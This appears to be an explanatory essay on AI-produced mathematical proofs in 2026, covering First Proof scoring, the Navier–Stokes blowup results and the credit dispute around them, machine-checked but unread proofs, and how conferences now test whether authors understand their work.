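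Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system that solves half of such problems on average would get seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time, but nine or more only about 1% of the time. ProofCouncil's score is therefore much stronger evidence than GPT-6 Astra's that a system can solve most problems of this kind.

Negative scoring rewards a system for knowing when it is likely to be wrong. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, then an answer with probability p of being correct earns on average

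p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An answer is worth sending only if p is greater than 1/2. Siege, a system from Anthropic, sent no answer to five of the ten problems, and its answers to three of the other five passed. Kimi K3 might have scored better by sending nothing, because the referees found major errors in every answer it submitted.

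## How a result is understood, credited and accepted

The First Proof referees knew that somebody wanted each answer, because the problems came from mathematicians' own research. If a system sends out a theorem of its own, readers may accept that it is true and still ask why it is true, whether it is new, why it matters and who found it.

As the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, publishing a paper used to announce a result, identify the people who had contributed to it, and show that they understood it. For three centuries nobody needed to separate these functions, because only someone who understood a deep theorem could prove it. AI systems can now produce proofs that no person has understood.

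### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, illustrates the difference with two proofs of one theorem. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 4² + 7². The theorem says that this always happens. One can prove it with school algebra by multiplying out both sides of

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

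This proof is correct, but it doesn't seem to explain where the formula comes from. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The *norm* of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. For example, 5 is the norm of 2 + i, 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i, and 65 is the norm of their product, 4 + 7i.

Lean would accept either proof, but someone who has followed the second can adapt it to prove other results. Replacing i with a square root of −2 shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

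Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities that a student, a neural network or a whole community could have. By that definition, a machine can understand mathematics, and people can test whether it does by sending it new problems.

### Thurston's view and its critics

The topologist William Thurston thought that the purpose of mathematics was human understanding. His 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics* gives the example of people new to computers, who might print out the first 10,000 primes, then realise that they didn't want a list of answers. Likewise, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a long computer calculation in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, the proof caused controversy. Thurston thought that few of the people who objected doubted the theorem, but that they still wanted a proof they could understand.

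Thurston had also seen correct theorems damage a subject. As a young man he quickly proved many results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although many questions remained. He blamed his papers, which assumed a background that newcomers didn't have, and a system that gave people credit only for new theorems. This is one man's account of his own career, but it shows that the problem is older than AI.

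*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a major theorem without publishing a complete proof. Thurston understood his proof but had not fully written it out, whereas many AI proofs are fully written out but not understood.

Thurston wrote that knowledge exists mainly in people's minds and that documents only support it. His example was Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed before anyone had checked the details. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston was exceptionally gifted and that most mathematicians rely on the written literature. They also pointed out, in December 1993, that the details of Wiles's proof were still unsettled. Each side was partly right,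 since the proof had a serious gap but Wiles repaired it.

Several mathematicians have restated Thurston's view in response to AI. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Referees look for errors and help a field absorb a result, but a proof checker speeds up only the search for errors.

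David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes what can happen when nobody absorbs a proof. The company Math Inc produced a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning theorems about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and people who maintain Mathlib were angry because they had been working on the same theorems and couldn't easily reuse the company's code. Somebody would have to reorganise it into general definitions and lemmas, and would get little credit for that work.

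*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further, arguing that a machine-checked proof nobody can read transmits a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". This undervalues the bit, because a checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, even one nobody had read, would establish the conclusions of the many proved statements of the form "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". For example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers in 1976 that always works if the hypothesis is true. An unreadable proof also contains an argument, which someone may manage to extract later.

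The opposing view is that a checked theorem is a result regardless of who understands it. Bessis quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who described mathematics as a "closed system" with rules, like chess and Go. If that is right, a machine that proves more theorems is better at mathematics. Bessis disagrees, but he concedes it could be worth spending 10 billion dollars on mathematics nobody understands if it helped engineers build fusion reactors. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

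De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish an answer from a solution in *After Math*. A checked proof answers whether a statement is true, but they think a solution must also give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. This is partly a choice about words. Still, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, and the institute has said it wants a proof for the sake of understanding as well as certainty.

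### A question about fluids that needs no measurements

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that doesn't compress:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side is the sum of friction, pressure and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid's volume stays constant.

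The Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem requires no measurements. An engineer predicting how honey flows has to measure its viscosity, but a mathematician working on the problem can make any viscosity equal to 1 by changing the unit of time. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) writes the unforced equation in this form, with no physical constants. The problem is then purely about functions, namely whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

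Mathematicians call this *blowup*, and it can happen in much simpler equations. If y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t) at time t. So y is 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and it has no value at time 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against blowup by smoothing out the motion.

Real fluids consist of molecules, so blowup in the equations has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Tao (2026) also thought an answer would not radically change how people predict the weather.

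The official description requires a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that an unforced flow always stays smooth in infinite space, and B is the same claim for a space that repeats itself. Statement C is that some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in infinite space, and D is the same claim for the repeating space.

### Eighty-eight hours in September

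On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The speed grows without limit, but the energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, a region of width r moving at speed 1/r has an energy of roughly its volume times the square of its speed, r³/r² = r, which shrinks with r.

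OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Problems had been solved. OpenAI gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. About 100 agents first found blowup in the unforced Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

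The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. Gamburd gives the length as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote soon afterwards, he knew of nobody who had publicly said they had read it all.

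### Who had seen what, and when

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published their own blowup results for the Euler equations and two related systems, with a smooth outside force. They used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's.

Both teams relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid without AI. The method builds a flow in layers. Tao (2026) explains that the larger, slower variations make small ripples grow exponentially, until the ripples take over and amplify still smaller ones. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rough outside force for the method to work, while the Millennium Problem requires a smooth one.

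| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain forced blowup for the Euler equations |
| 22 August | They have a version that Lean accepts |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumours and launches its agents |
| 5 September | The agents find a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check, and Buckmaster speaks to its staff |
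| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, just before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Scientific American reports that most experts omit the outside force when they write down the problem, because they assume it makes no difference. So Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's result used one. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the new model had been trained on them, and says he got no answer. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, had pushed to leave Alpöge out as an author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

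OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It could not rule out, however, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) reports a firmer statement from the company, that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. That would rule out influence from the August breakthrough, but not from the earlier months of the project.

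Comparing the proofs can't settle the dispute. Similarities could come from private drafts or from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, which the agents could read. Differences don't rule out a hint, since a hint may only tell someone where to look. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour inspired its effort. The rumour contained no mathematics, but it led the company to spend "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

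To find out more, an investigator would need training records, prompt logs and notes of conversations. A Lean file contains none of these, and even a reliable date on it would not show what its author had read. Collas had written a few weeks earlier that "no kernel adjudicates attribution".

The parties agreed on some points. OpenAI recognised that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to prove blowup for the forced Euler equations, and said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Within a week, while the argument over credit was still going on, the Clay Institute was considering an announcement that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Gamburd.

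### The November results

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This result is stronger than OpenAI's, which had left open whether a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, as statement A says. The new proof shows that A is false, and it also proves C, because C allows the outside force to be zero.

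Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced that day by how "digested" they were:

- The most digested was a proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, which came with a paper that people can read.
- Next was the Navier–Stokes proof. Its strategy is clear: compute an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. But the paper still needed a proper rewrite.
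- The least digested was Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which an internal AI model had produced. It was enormous and existed only in Lean.

Bessis had imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. When something close to it did happen, people started working out the proof's strategy in an online discussion. Tao expected this to take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to help. In September, Buckmaster had explained the main ideas of the forced Euler proof to Tao over the phone.

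Readers don't necessarily need a human to answer their questions about a system's proof. A system that communicates only through messages could answer them, provided that it was still running and could explain its reasons. Collas complains that OpenAI named nobody readers could write to when it published solutions to ten open problems in August, but a company could provide a contact without giving its system a body.

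### Proofs that experts have worked through

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had an easier reception. The conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read, and it implies that for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one on most random inputs. If a quantum computer's answer varies at all but depends on only a few reads, at least one bit of the input must noticeably affect it. An ordinary computer can therefore read that bit, then the next most influential one, and continue until it can predict the answer.

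The startup Physical Superintelligence announced the proof in early November 2026. *The Quantum Insider* reported that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found it on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, wrote that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it. People can therefore understand at least some AI proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof had the same kind of certificate in September, but no reader could vouch for having understood all of it.

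Conference organisers have started to ask authors for evidence that they understand their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must come with a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

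Public submissions put an author's reputation at risk, and the limit of five makes people choose what to submit. The video is easier to fake, because an author could read out a script that an AI model had written. Live questioning would be a stronger test because the author couldn't predict the questions, just as a prover in an interactive proof can't predict the verifier's. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty want committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 or later, along with any earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Both sets of rules are ways to assess the people who put their names on a paper, even if an AI system wrote it.

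### What a writer has to know about readers

To write a paper that mathematicians will accept, a system needs to know what its readers already know. A number theorist who reads that norms multiply can supply the rest of the second proof about sums of squares, but a school student first has to learn what i is. Thurston found that he could explain part of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow it. For other parts, the topologists needed the hour.

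A writer also has to know what readers will find hard. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt's complaint that the main ideas and obstacles were often "completely unclear" in AI solutions from the first round of First Proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a model trained only for formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which would look polished and pass every check but give readers little insight.

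Judging whether a result is new requires knowing the literature, where a machine may have an advantage. Bessis once had what felt like his most original idea, then found it was essentially the same as a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He estimates that a professional mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions. A language model may have trained on most of them, though it may not be able to identify which ones its idea came from.

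A system can learn from lists of prize problems that mathematicians care about Navier–Stokes, but predicting which questions they will care about next is harder. Bessis says that proving one of his best theorems was easy, and that the hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the right definitions.

Nearly all of this knowledge is social, and hardly any of it concerns physical objects. Gamburd says mathematics is recorded entirely in text, so a system that handles only text can reach all of it. Thurston's experience suggests this isn't quite true. As a student he learned that some accepted facts had no written source, and that experts knew certain published theorems to be false. He also thought people communicate mathematics best face to face, with gestures, drawings and sound effects. Specialists could often explain a new proof to each other in minutes this way,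 while reading the paper might take them hours or days.

But Thurston filled the gaps in his knowledge largely by asking people, and a system can ask questions by message. Text can also replace some of what people pick up in person. Collas reports that AI companies found published papers and online forums inadequate as training material, so they paid mathematicians to write more. Some of the missing knowledge was apparently unwritten, but people could write much of it down. The experts who graded the second round of First Proof also judged how well the answers were written, and AI systems still received passing grades on most of the problems. People had chosen those problems, so the test provides little evidence about whether a system can find questions that matter.

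According to Gamburd, the number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test in which a prover with no access to outside data or theory would try to prove the Ramanujan conjecture. This is a statement about a sequence of whole numbers that Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s using a great deal of advanced theory. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, because theorems like this depend on theories that mathematicians built over generations, partly to explain ideas to one another. If he is right, a system may need other people's explanations to find such proofs, as well as to present them.
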